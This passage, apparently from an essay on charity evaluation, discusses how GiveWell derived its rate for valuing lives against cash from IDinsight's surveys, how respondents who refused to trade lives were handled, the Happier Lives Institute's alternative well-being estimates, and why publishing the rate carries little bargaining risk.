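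IDinsight suggests that GiveWell may be among the world's most democratic private foundations. GiveWell pays IDinsight for the surveys, so IDinsight has an interest in that claim. The survey led GiveWell to value lives more highly, but the people surveyed had no vote on the final rate and couldn't veto it. GiveWell also questions whether it should simply defer to them. Someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants has more reason to defer than someone who thinks it can be measured in other ways.

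GiveWell didn't treat refusals to trade lives for cash as a veto. It argued that valuing a life at more than $10 million was an extraordinary result, which would imply that governments in poorer countries should act very differently. A respondent could reply that those governments are wrong. But Redfern and colleagues found that some people kept choosing to save lives because they doubted that the cash would be handed out or used well. Surveyors could have separated these people's beliefs from their values by asking them to assume that it would be.

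Using the median would have been a more open way to handle the refusals. Eight percent of respondents always chose cash, and about half of the 54 percent who switched did so at $30,000 per life or less, so the median respondent's weight was above 105 but finite. In Ghana, however, the median respondent refused to switch, so the median would have given the Ghanaian respondents alone no usable rate.

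Other critics question the use of stated preferences. The Happier Lives Institute instead estimated the rate from effects on well-being. It got 154 if death is as bad as the loss of the good life a person would have had, but 33 on a view that counts death as less bad for young children because they have weaker psychological ties to their future selves. The choice between these views changes the rate almost fivefold, and a larger survey about cash wouldn't resolve that choice. In a comment on GiveWell's blog, Mark Laichena suggested looking at how households and elected leaders in these communities spend money. GiveWell replied that it was reviewing such evidence. It has also said that it isn't satisfied with its approach and that many people, including some of its own staff, would choose very different weights.

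GiveWell uses its rate to choose grants and has never had to bargain with an opponent over it, so it can publish the rate without an outsider using it to push for a worse deal. It can also use a different standard for income programs without much risk, whereas a delegate that switched between two rates could reverse its own deals at a loss.
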